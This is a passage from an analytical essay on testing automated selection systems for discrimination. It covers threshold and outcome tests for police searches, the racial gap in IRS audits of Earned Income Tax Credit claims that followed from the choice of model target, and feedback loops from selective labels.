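1. The officer sums up everything visible at the stop as a probability *p* that the driver has contraband. The model treats *p* as a random draw from a bell-shaped or skewed curve (a beta distribution), with its own average and spread for each race in each department.
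2. The officer searches if *p* is at or above the threshold *t* for that race in that department, and otherwise lets the driver go.
3. A search finds contraband with probability *p*.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above *t*, and the hit rate is the average of *p* within that share:

search rate = Pr(*p* ≥ *t*), hit rate = E[*p* | *p* ≥ *t*].

These equations have too many unknowns to solve directly. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 400 combinations. Each has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates, so researchers have 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

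To close the gap, the model restricts how risk can vary. It builds each curve from one set of numbers for the race and another for the department. If the odds that a stopped driver has contraband are twice as high for one race as for another in one city, they must be twice as high in every city. A similar rule applies to the spread of the curves. This reduces the numbers needed for the curves from 800 to 206, leaving 606 unknowns including the thresholds. A Bayesian calculation finds the combinations of values that best explain the data, and pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the overall pattern.

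The test therefore estimates thresholds from differences between departments, which works only if risk varies between places in the regular way the model requires.

### What it found on American roads

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The fourth column below shows the share of stopped drivers whom officers searched without finding anything, which is the search rate multiplied by the share of searches that found nothing.

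| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Searched in vain | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 2.1% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 3.8% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 3.3% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 1.3% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates for white and black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, but the threshold estimated by the threshold test is close to the one for white drivers.

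The tests' results differ most in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and found contraband in 16% of those searches, compared with 2% and 13% for white drivers. The outcome test would suggest discrimination against white drivers. But the threshold test estimates that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers only when it was at least 9%. On this account, the hit rate was higher for black drivers because a small group of them were obviously likely to be carrying contraband. Stops of black drivers were also three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search on the ground that the officer had seen suspected contraband, which gives this explanation some independent support.

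The researchers tested their result in several ways. They split the stops by year, time of day, age and gender, and each time found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. They also replaced race with the day of the week, which should not matter much, and found little difference between days. When they counted only searches based on "probable cause", a stricter legal standard, and excluded those probably prompted by a driver's probation status, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers.

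Pierson and colleagues obtained similar results for state patrols. Searches of white and black drivers had the same hit rate, 28%, while the rate for Hispanic drivers was 22%. Using data from nine states, they estimated thresholds of 20% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. In their data the outcome test would have missed the gap between black and white drivers.

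### Doubts about the test's assumptions

Different combinations of risks and thresholds can fit the same data, so the data alone cannot determine the thresholds, and a model that fits well may have the wrong ones. Goel, who helped invent the threshold test, raises this objection with Gaebler in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025). They also object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

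Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, ran the threshold test separately on police stops of New York pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, using only times of day that are light in some seasons and dark in others. Darkness makes it harder for officers to see a person's race, but it should hardly change how many people of each race carry contraband. Yet the test's risk estimates for the same racial groups differed greatly between daylight and darkness.

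Yuan and Ye's version requires the risks to be the same in both conditions and does not let the threshold rise after dark. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the original test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. It still needs an assumed shape for the risk curve. On the New York data, both versions indicated that police favoured white people, so the size of the gap is more in doubt than its direction.

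Gaebler and Goel's own *robust outcome test* assumes less. It signals a double standard only if officers search one group more often but find contraband on that group less often. It requires the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that one group's share of the people at each risk level must either rise steadily or fall steadily as risk increases. Broadly, this holds if one group is riskier throughout and officers can judge both groups about equally well.

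The proof, in the preprint *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), has two cases. Suppose officers search black drivers at a higher rate than white drivers but with a lower hit rate. If black drivers are the riskier group, an equal or higher threshold would have given them a hit rate at least as high as white drivers', but their hit rate is lower. If they are the less risky group, an equal or higher threshold would have given them a search rate no higher than white drivers', but their search rate is higher. In both cases, officers must be applying a lower threshold to black drivers.

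The robust test, applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, indicated discrimination against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people. Gaebler and Goel consider that result implausible given earlier research. This is a weak reason to prefer their test, and the proof is a better one, because some of the earlier research used the same disputed family of methods.

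The robust test can also be wrong. It often misses moderate double standards when base rates differ a lot, and it can indicate a double standard where none exists when one group is easier to judge than the other. In the preprint's example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test would wrongly indicate that the bank held the second group to a higher standard. The threshold test can in principle handle such cases because it allows the spread of risk to differ by race, but only under the stronger assumptions.

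An auditor with access to an AI system can avoid much of this difficulty. The system's threshold is a number in its settings, and the auditor can look at the cases just above it. Suppose that among people who barely crossed the threshold, 10% of citizens but only 5% of foreigners had something wrong with their claims. The agency is then checking foreigners on weaker evidence, even though it uses the same threshold for both groups. Gaebler and Goel likewise argue that a bank applies a double standard, intentionally or not, when it uses one threshold for scores that misjudge a group's risk.

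### Objections to a single threshold

The premise that the chance of a find justifies a check ignores the value of the find and the cost of the check. In the £50 review above, a 5% chance of finding a wrong claim worth £1,000 would justify a check. Police may also have reason to use a lower threshold when they suspect a more serious crime, or in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood where another search takes little extra effort. A defender of the view can accept this and require only that the rule never mention group membership. But Gaebler and Goel warn that if officers use a lower threshold in neighbourhoods where many minorities live, a comparison within each neighbourhood will show equal treatment even though minorities are searched on weaker evidence overall.

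The efficiency argument also assumes that whoever selects people can rank them by risk. If so, officers who search more drivers should reach less suspicious ones and find contraband in a smaller share of their searches. Feigenberg and Miller found no such relation among Texas highway troopers in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*. They conclude that the troopers could search all racial groups at equal rates without finding less contraband. This undermines the efficiency defence of unequal search rates in Texas, but it matters less for a model shown to rank cases better than chance.

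Scores can also be less informative for one group. Suppose 12% of claims from both long-term residents and recent arrivals are wrong. The agency has years of records on the residents, so its model gives 20% of them a risk of 52% and the rest a risk of 2%. It knows little about the recent arrivals and gives each of them a risk of 12%. All these scores are accurate on average. With a threshold of 10%, the agency checks a fifth of the residents and every recent arrival. If it raises the threshold to 15%, it still checks the same fifth of residents but no recent arrivals.

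One reply is that the agency should apply its threshold to the evidence it could reasonably have obtained, not just the evidence it has. Gaebler and Goel note that when one group is much harder to judge, the decision-makers may be ignoring useful information. American lenders once ignored such information to justify refusing loans to minorities. The reply is sound where the information already exists, but otherwise the agency may have to ask recent arrivals for more documents, which is itself a check.

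Biased findings are a problem for every test described here. Suppose that reviewers find real errors in 20% of the foreigners' claims that the system flags, and wrongly reject another 10%. The recorded hit rate is 30%. If the rate for citizens is also 30%, and all of those findings are correct, the double standard disappears from the data. Gaebler and Goel think that police generally recorded contraband accurately, but a benefits reviewer's decision often rests on judgement. An agency could ask a second reviewer, who doesn't know the claimant's nationality, to decide a sample of cases again. This objection leaves the principle of a single threshold intact, though it makes claims to have followed it harder to trust. (Biased findings do further damage if the agency trains its next model on them.)

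The most serious objection is that using the same threshold for everyone can burden innocent people in one group more than in another. In the example from Simoiu and colleagues, suppose that there are 10,000 drivers of each race and that 1,000 of each are the higher-risk type. Officers use the same threshold for both groups and search 1,000 drivers of each race. They search 250 innocent white drivers, or 2.7% of those who are innocent, and 500 innocent black drivers, or 5.3%. Innocent black drivers are nearly twice as likely to be searched because the officers have poorer evidence about black drivers, even though black drivers as a whole carry contraband less often (5.9% against 8.4%).

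Defenders of a single threshold can answer that equalising these rates would mean treating individuals worse because of their race. Officers could search about 240 more white drivers who each have a 1% chance of carrying contraband, and find it on two or three of them. Alternatively, they could ignore nearly half of the black drivers with a 50% chance of carrying it, while still searching every white driver with a 75% chance. Neither policy looks fair to the people it singles out or to the public it is meant to protect.

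This is a strong reply to the demand for equal rates, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because officers could also improve their evidence. If they could sort the 1,000 higher-risk black drivers into those with a 75% chance of carrying contraband and those with a 1% chance, they would need to search only the first group, about 660 drivers. They would still find contraband on almost 500, and the share of innocent black drivers they searched would fall from 5.3% to 1.8%.

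## What the system is told to look for: tax audits

An officer who searches a car for contraband either finds some or doesn't, but many agencies first have to decide what counts as a find. A taxpayer can hide income, inflate a deduction or claim a credit for a child who lived somewhere else. A tax agency can make any one of these, or all of them added together, its model's *target*, which is what the model learns to predict.

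Changing a model's target, meaning what it is told to look for, changes who gets checked, even if the model is accurate, everyone faces the same threshold and the data contain nothing about race. American tax audits are an unusually well-documented example because researchers could test several targets on the same set of returns.

### Audits by mail and frozen refunds

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes in the United States. In an audit, it asks a taxpayer to back up what their return says. It conducts about 70% of audits by mail, and these usually cover a few items, such as whether a child lived with the taxpayer. If the IRS receives no reply by the due date, it generally disallows the item. In the other audits, an examiner meets the taxpayer and may go through a business's books.

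Some audits start before the IRS has paid a refund, and the agency then freezes the money until the audit ends. Taxpayers who never answer usually lose what they claimed. A low-income family may need the refund for rent or car repairs.

Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-income workers. The credit is *refundable*, meaning the government pays people the difference if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. It goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and up to $6,143 for one with three or more.

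The rules about children are complicated. The child must be related to the taxpayer in one of several listed ways, live with the taxpayer for more than half the year, and generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. A man who helps support his partner's child can claim the child if the couple are married, but generally not if they only live together.

In recent years, around 40% or more of audits of individuals have been of returns claiming the EITC. In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its EITC audits by mail, and about two thirds began before the refund was paid. A program called the Dependent Database selected roughly three quarters of these EITC audits. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the program works. The program compares each return with child custody and birth records and applies rules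 to flag suspicious claims. A second model scores the flagged returns. The IRS then audits them, starting with the highest scores, until it has filled its planned workload, and no employee reviews the selection.

### Inferring race from names and places

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers for their race, so nobody could directly count how many black taxpayers it audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate the difference in audit rates between black and other taxpayers. The team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, had access to about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them. It also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers that the IRS had carried out for research from 2010 to 2014.

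For each return, the researchers used the main filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability *b* that the filer was black. They started with the black share of the population and updated the estimate with each clue. A name that is more common among black people or an address in a mostly black neighbourhood raises the probability. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, first names, surnames and addresses are unrelated. That is probably false, but the results were similar when the researchers used only neighbourhoods.

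The method shows that many taxpayers are probably not black, but it can seldom identify someone as black with confidence. About 77% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being black of 10% or less, and only 4.4% had one of 90% or more. The researchers therefore used the probabilities themselves and calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one that should underestimate it and one that should overestimate it.

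The first, the *probabilistic estimator*, divides each taxpayer between the two groups, so someone with a 0.9 probability of being black counts as nine tenths of a black taxpayer and one tenth of a non-black one. The second, the *linear estimator*, fits a straight line to audit rates plotted against the probabilities, then calculates the difference between the line's values at probabilities 0 and 1.

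An invented example shows how the two can bracket the truth. Suppose there are two towns with 10,000 taxpayers each.

| | Town 1 (10% black) | Town 2 (90% black) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit rate, black taxpayers | 1.5% (15 of 1,000) | 2.0% (180 of 9,000) |
| Audit rate, other taxpayers | 0.5% (45 of 9,000) | 1.0% (10 of 1,000) |
| Audit rate, everyone | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The true audit rates are 1.95% for black taxpayers and 0.55% for the rest, a gap of 1.40 percentage points. A researcher who knows only the last row and each town's racial make-up has to estimate that gap. The probabilistic estimator assumes that everyone in a town has the same chance of an audit, so it misses the difference between races within each town and gives 1.04 points. The linear estimator attributes the whole difference between the towns to race, although taxpayers of both races face more audits in the second town.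 It gives 1.3 / 0.8, or 1.63 points.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold on average: among people with the same *b*, the IRS audits black taxpayers more, and among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher *b* more. (If both relationships run the other way, the estimates swap roles.)

Both conditions can be tested where people's race is on record, as it is in North Carolina's voter registration files. The team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to those files and found that both conditions held, for taxpayers in general and for EITC claimants. Matches in six other states gave similar results. For taxpayers who don't claim the EITC, the test of the second condition was inconclusive, so the upper estimate for them is less reliable.

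### The size of the gap

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of black taxpayers and 0.43% of the rest. The gap came almost entirely from mail audits, and the team found similar results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as those who don't, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Most of it, 70% to 73% by the team's main calculation, comes from the difference in audit rates between black and other EITC claimants. (Other ways of splitting up the gap give anything from 32% to 83%.) Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The Journal of Accountancy, covering an earlier version of the study, reported that black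 taxpayers made 21% of the claims and were the subject of 43% of the audits. The gap was especially wide for unmarried men claiming dependents.

Since the selection of EITC returns is largely automated and race is not an input, officials who treat identical returns differently are an unlikely cause. Another possibility is that black claimants understate their tax more. To test this, the researchers had to know how often the IRS audits people who understate by a given amount, including those it never looked at. The random audits show how common each amount is in each group, and the ordinary audits show how common it is among the people selected. For people of race *j* who understate their tax by amount *k*, Bayes' rule then gives

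Pr(audit | *j*, *k*) = Pr(*k* | audited, *j*) × Pr(audit | *j*) / Pr(*k* | *j*).

Black claimants tended to understate their tax by more, but at every level of understatement the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants. Differences in unpaid tax therefore can't explain the whole gap.

### Two targets with opposite results

The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They took the EITC returns that the IRS had audited at random, so that the errors on each were known, and pretended that the IRS could audit only 1.45% of them, the actual share in 2014. They ranked the returns by one of two targets:

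- *overclaimed credits*, the amount that the taxpayer wrongly claimed in the EITC and two other refundable credits
- *total underreported tax*, which also includes tax unpaid because of hidden income or inflated deductions.

For each target, they tried both a model that predicted the amounts from information the IRS has at the time, and an "oracle" that ranked returns by the true amounts. No agency could use the oracle, but it shows what a perfectly accurate model would do. Of the two methods for estimating the gap, the audit rates below use the one that gives the lower estimate.

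| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Returns with tax understated | Average understatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90% | $10,164 |
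| Total underreported tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |

A search for overclaimed credits selects black claimants more often, while a search for total underreported tax selects them less often. About nine in ten of the returns chosen by each predictive model understated the tax owed, so someone who compared only these hit rates would judge the models equally good.

This happens because people misreport their taxes in different ways. Suppose one claimant wrongly gets $5,000 in credits for two nephews who lived with her for only five months of the year. Another, a self-employed builder, hides most of his income, so he appears poor enough for the EITC. He wrongly gets $3,000 in credits and avoids $12,000 in tax. Ranking them by overclaimed credits puts the aunt first, with $5,000 to his $3,000, but ranking them by total underreported tax puts the builder first, with $15,000 to her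 $5,000. The law caps the credits but hidden income has no limit, so the largest totals mostly come from people like the builder.

In the random audits, about 27% of black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. Black claimants were almost as likely as others to underreport business income, but less likely to underreport very large amounts. About 0.05% of black claimants and 0.21% of others were in the top 1% for underreported business income.

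Elzayn and colleagues suggest a possible reason why errors about children differ by race, though they do not try to establish it. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and the rules stop unmarried people from claiming a partner's child. If this is right, part of the racial gap comes from the law that defines an error, and a model that searches accurately for such errors will reproduce that part.

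If the system targeted the predicted total of underreported tax, audit rates would still be unequal, with other claimants almost four times as likely to be audited as black claimants. An objection to the present gap based only on the difference in rates would apply to this gap too. The better argument for the change is that the audits would pursue larger amounts of unpaid tax. An agency could also combine the two targets, and the study recommends shifting towards total underreported tax "at least in part".

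### What remains uncertain about the IRS's own model

The national gap in audit rates and the simulated reversal are well supported, although the simulations use far fewer returns than the national comparison. It is less certain that the IRS's choice of target caused the actual gap. The agency showed the researchers how it selects returns but doesn't let them publish details that could help people avoid audits.

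The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model with that target, using similar data, produced almost the same racial gap as the IRS. The IRS also mainly audited returns with high predicted overclaims, and its audits were much more weakly associated with predicted total underreporting.

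The choice of target explains only part of the audit gap between black and other claimants. The actual gap was 1.96 percentage points, while the oracle, a perfect search for overclaimed credits, produced a gap of 1.08, a little over half as large. Prediction errors may account for much of the rest. The birth records that the IRS uses to confirm who a child's parents are were more often missing the father's identity when the taxpayer was black, and a father missing from the record is harder to recognize as an eligible parent. The researchers call their evidence on prediction errors suggestive. IRS researchers have separately reported that errors in judging children's residence and relationships appear to raise the audit risk for black claimants.

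### Unanswered letters

The GAO report identifies another problem with the target. Until 2024, the scoring model was trained on past audits to predict whether an audit would end in a "change" to the return. But the IRS also recorded a change when it had frozen a refund and the taxpayer didn't reply or didn't send enough proof. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits selected through the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer didn't respond.

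A model trained on such results learns to find both people whose claims are wrong and people who don't answer letters. Some of those who don't answer may be entitled to the money, and may have moved or not understood the letter. IRS research found that black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. The IRS judges its audits mainly by the *no-change rate*, the share that leave the return as it was, also called the false discovery rate. Counting unanswered letters as changes lowers this rate and so makes the system look more accurate.

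IRS officials told GAO that, according to earlier research, few of the people who didn't respond would have qualified for the EITC. They also estimated that counting unanswered letters as wrong claims exaggerates the error rate to a similar degree for black taxpayers and others. If so, the practice does little to widen the racial gap. But this is hard to verify, because the IRS knows least about the people who didn't respond.

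GAO also found that some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. It found that, because of how the model combined its 44 rules for predicting a change, a return could score lower than another even if it broke all the same rules and more, just as adding a weak sign of error to a strong one lowers their average. The IRS replaced the scoring model in 2024. In tests, the new model had a lower no-change rate, but many of the audits it selected also ended without an adequate response.

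### Whether people underpay, or by how much

Targets can also differ in whether they count errors or dollars. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied this choice across all taxpayers, using the same random audits but focusing on income rather than race. Most statistical measures of fairness concern *horizontal equity*, which means treating similar people alike. *Vertical equity* means treating different people in appropriately different ways, as when a tax system takes more from those who earn more.

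In the random audits, the top tenth of earners were the most likely to have understated their tax by more than $200, and they also understated it by the largest average amount. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people in the second, third and fourth tenths, with incomes of about $6,700 to $26,000, at higher rates than people in any tenth above them. Black and colleagues therefore explored the idea that audit rates should rise with income, or at least not fall. They acknowledge that a full theory would also have to consider the burden audits place on taxpayers, how well audits deter cheating, and how they fit with tax rates and penalties.

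They compared models that each selected 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year. Some models predicted whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200 (*classification*). Others predicted the amount (*regression*).

| Model | Target | Audits finding nothing substantial | Tax detected per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | Whether | 12.8% | $6.1 billion |
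| Random forest | Whether | 3.5% | $3.1 billion |
| Random forest | How much | 23.3% | $10.2 billion |
| Oracle | How much | 0% | $29.4 billion |

A *random forest* combines the results of many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns than the linear model. When it predicted whether people had underpaid, it was very accurate and rarely selected anyone who hadn't, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. Small errors by people on modest incomes are easier to predict, and a model with this target ranks a 95% chance of a $300 error above a 60% chance of a $50,000 error, even though the second is worth far more on average. When the same kind of model predicted amounts, it mostly selected people with high incomes and found more than three times as much tax.

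However, this improvement would come with more unnecessary audits. At 1.1 million audits a year, the model that predicts whether people underpaid would select about 39,000 taxpayers whose returns had nothing substantial wrong. The model that predicts how much they underpaid would select about 260,000 such taxpayers. This second group would be better off on average and more likely to have an accountant, but someone who thinks the main unfairness is auditing compliant people could reasonably prefer the first model.

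Black and colleagues also kept the first target and tried to force the random forest to treat income groups equally. Requiring equal selection rates cut the tax detected to $2.8 billion, and requiring equal true positive and false positive rates cut it to $0.5 billion. The rates still weren't equal in practice, because the method applied the requirements to the model's predictions for everyone, while the audits went only to the 0.644% with the highest scores. A direct rule that audit rates must not fall as income rises cost much less, about $50 million, but still produced less than a third of the revenue from predicting amounts.

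(The two studies concern different choices. In the study of race, switching between predicting whether credits were overclaimed and predicting the dollars overclaimed did not account for the gap. What mattered there was which kinds of error the target included.)

### What audits cost and bring in

Price gives the IRS a strong reason to audit EITC claimants. According to Elzayn and colleagues, an audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370 in staff time, while an audit of any other EITC return costs about $23. If the IRS switched its target to total underreported tax and kept the number of EITC audits the same, the share with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. By my arithmetic the average

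 cost per audit would then rise from about $33 to $345. The simulated models suggest that each audit would also find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, which is far more than the extra cost. But finding tax is not the same as collecting it, and in the short run the IRS has a limited number of examiners who can audit a business. It would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns.

A fixed budget can therefore push audits back towards poorer people, whatever the target. Black and colleagues gave their models $125 million a year, about what the audits cost in 2010–14, and selected the returns with the highest predicted gain per dollar spent. Audits in the top tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, and nearly all the selected taxpayers had low incomes. The calculation probably overstates the gain from cheap audits, because it combines the cost of ordinary audits, often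 just a letter about one or two items, with the errors found in research audits, which examine a return almost line by line.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) use the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement records and reach a different conclusion. An extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, while a dollar spent on those with below-median incomes brings in $5. Most of this revenue comes from people paying more tax in the years after an audit, which adds at least three times the initial revenue. That ratio is similar across incomes, so audits of the rich, which bring in more at first, also bring in more later.

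The two results differ partly because the first counts only examiners' time and the errors on one year's return, while the second includes wider costs and later payments. The second is the better guide to where to spend more money. It also shows that audits of people on low incomes are worthwhile, since they bring in $5 for every dollar spent.

### The case for auditing EITC claims

Supporters of these audits can also point to the error rate. For years the government has estimated that about a quarter of EITC spending is improper. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the rate for refundable credits as a whole rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. IRS officials told GAO that such high rates warrant more enforcement, and that audits of EITC claims can outnumber others because they are narrow and quick. An audit before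 the refund is paid also stops a wrong payment from going out, which is easier than recovering money a family has already spent.

These are good reasons to audit some claims, but they don't establish how many to audit. Improper payments include honest mistakes under complicated rules, and clearer forms or a warning before filing might prevent those mistakes at lower cost than audits. The IRS estimated the total gap between taxes owed and taxes paid at about $540 billion a year for 2017–19, roughly twenty times the improper credits of 2025. Federal law requires the agency to measure improper payments, which takes some random audits, but it doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

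A mail audit costs the IRS little partly because the agency chooses to close the case when nobody answers its letter. It has begun to test the same approach with business deductions, asking for receipts by mail.

### The IRS's response

In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the Senate's finance committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He said that the IRS did not and would not consider race when selecting returns, and that it was examining whether to target "broader tax issues" instead of EITC overclaims. In a second letter that September, the IRS promised to conduct substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was preparing two pilots of new selection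 methods, whose results it promised to publish.

The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) attributed the gap in audit rates to missing data, old models, budget cuts and the rules on who may claim a child. It added that Congress, GAO and the Treasury's inspector general had contributed by pressing the IRS to audit more EITC claims. The subcommittee asked for an apology, the collection of data on race, and regular stress tests of the algorithms. It could not verify the IRS's suggestion that dishonest tax preparers had contributed to the gap. By the IRS's figures, 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers were black, compared with 20% of all claimants, a difference too small to explain an audit rate three times as high.

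The subcommittee overstated its case when it wrote that the algorithm selected black taxpayers more "even though there was no difference in underlying risk". The random audits did find differences, in errors about children and in the amounts understated. The stronger criticism is that the audit gap was larger than those differences could justify, and that the IRS had chosen to look for the kind of error where the differences were greatest.

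The inspector general's office, TIGTA, reviewed the changes. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

This cut spares many black claimants an audit, but on its own it doesn't change how the IRS chooses whom to audit. If the IRS had done 53% fewer audits in 2014 with the same selection method, the gap among EITC claimants would have shrunk from about 2 percentage points to 0.9, but a black claimant would still have been nearly three times as likely as another claimant to be audited.

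The two pilots change how the IRS selects returns for audit. One keeps the existing target, eligibility for credits, and uses machine learning to try to predict it more accurately. The other looks for wrongly claimed business expenses on returns that also claim refundable credits, and checks them by mail. The second pilot is closer to the change that the simulations support, and TIGTA reports that the IRS thought it might reduce the share of black taxpayers among the returns eligible for audit.

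TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the gap, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Officials also said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. Applying that principle requires deciding whether $5,000 in overclaimed credits and $5,000 in tax on hidden income are similar, and whoever chooses the system's target has already made that decision.

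In 2024, the IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including that it leave unanswered letters out of the no-change rate and check the reliability of the databases on children. GAO still listed all six as open in January 2025, and the IRS planned to finish several of the tasks later that year or in 2026.

The IRS has become smaller and more dependent on software. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its headcount has barely recovered despite more than 4,000 hires this year. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. With fewer examiners and a rising rate of improper credits, the IRS has more reason to return to cheap audits by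 mail. A target that favours those audits would again send more of the letters to black claimants.

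## Learning only from the people already checked

Researchers could compare targets for the IRS because the agency audits some taxpayers at random. Most organisations learn whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checks it, and they train their next model on those findings. Amsterdam, for example, trained Smart Check on past investigations, which did not cover applications that caseworkers had approved without investigating.

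A system that learns only from people already checked has a problem called *selective labels*. The recorded outcome of a case, its label, exists only where an earlier decision led someone to look. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others, and notes that medical researchers had long known a similar problem as verification bias. If only certain patients get the definitive test for a disease, their results can make a quicker test look more or less accurate than it is.

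Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, A and B, and 10% of the claims in each are wrong. The agency checks 600 people in A and 400 in B, picked at random within each group, and finds 60 and 40 wrong claims. If it divides these findings by the size of each group, it gets base rates of 0.6% and 0.4%. A appears to have 50% more wrong claims than B, and both rates are far too low because the records leave out the wrong claims the agency didn't check, 940 in A and 960 in B.

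Dividing by the number of checks would give the right answer, 10% for both groups, but only because the agency picked people at random within each group. If it had picked the most suspicious claims, the hit rate would be a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. Accuracy figures have the same weakness because they may cover only the cases with known outcomes (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026).

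An agency can try to predict the missing outcomes with a second model, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explores. But if that model also learns only from checked cases, its predictions are reliable only if unchecked people resemble checked people with the same recorded characteristics. The two groups may differ, for example, if caseworkers chose whom to check partly because of something they heard on the phone but didn't record.

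### When the gap grows, persists or closes

Now suppose the agency makes 1,000 checks every year and uses last year's findings to divide them between the groups. It finds more wrong claims in A because it checked more people in A, takes this as evidence that A is riskier, and looks there again. The result depends on the rule it uses to divide the checks. The table shows how many of the 1,000 checks go to group A.

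| Rule for dividing the checks | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move 100 checks a year to the group with more findings | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Divide in proportion to findings | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Split 200 equally, divide the rest in proportion to findings | 600 | 580 | 564 | 551 | 541 |
| Divide in proportion to hit rates | 600 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

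The gap in scrutiny between the groups grows if the agency overreacts to the difference in findings. If it reacts in exact proportion, the original inequality persists, even though nobody makes a new mistake. The gap closes if the agency reserves some checks for both groups or accounts for how closely it checked each group.

The proportional rule becomes unstable once the true base rates differ. If the rates are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the ratio of checks on A to checks on B after *t* years is

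(600 / 400) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> / *p*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If claims are wrong only slightly more often in group B than in group A (11% versus 10%), B starts getting more checks than A in the sixth year and gets more than 90% of them after 28 years.

Real agencies usually check the most suspicious claims first, which can weaken the loop. Suppose the first 400 checks in either group find 80 wrong claims and the next 200 find only 20. A then has 100 findings from 600 checks and B has 80 from 400, so the proportional rule gives A 556 checks the following year instead of 600. But this requires a model that ranks B's claims as well as A's, despite being trained on fewer of them. If the model ranks B's claims less well, retraining may not fix it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which considers decisions such as loans, gives an example in which repeatedly training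 only on the observed cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

### The proof for predictive policing

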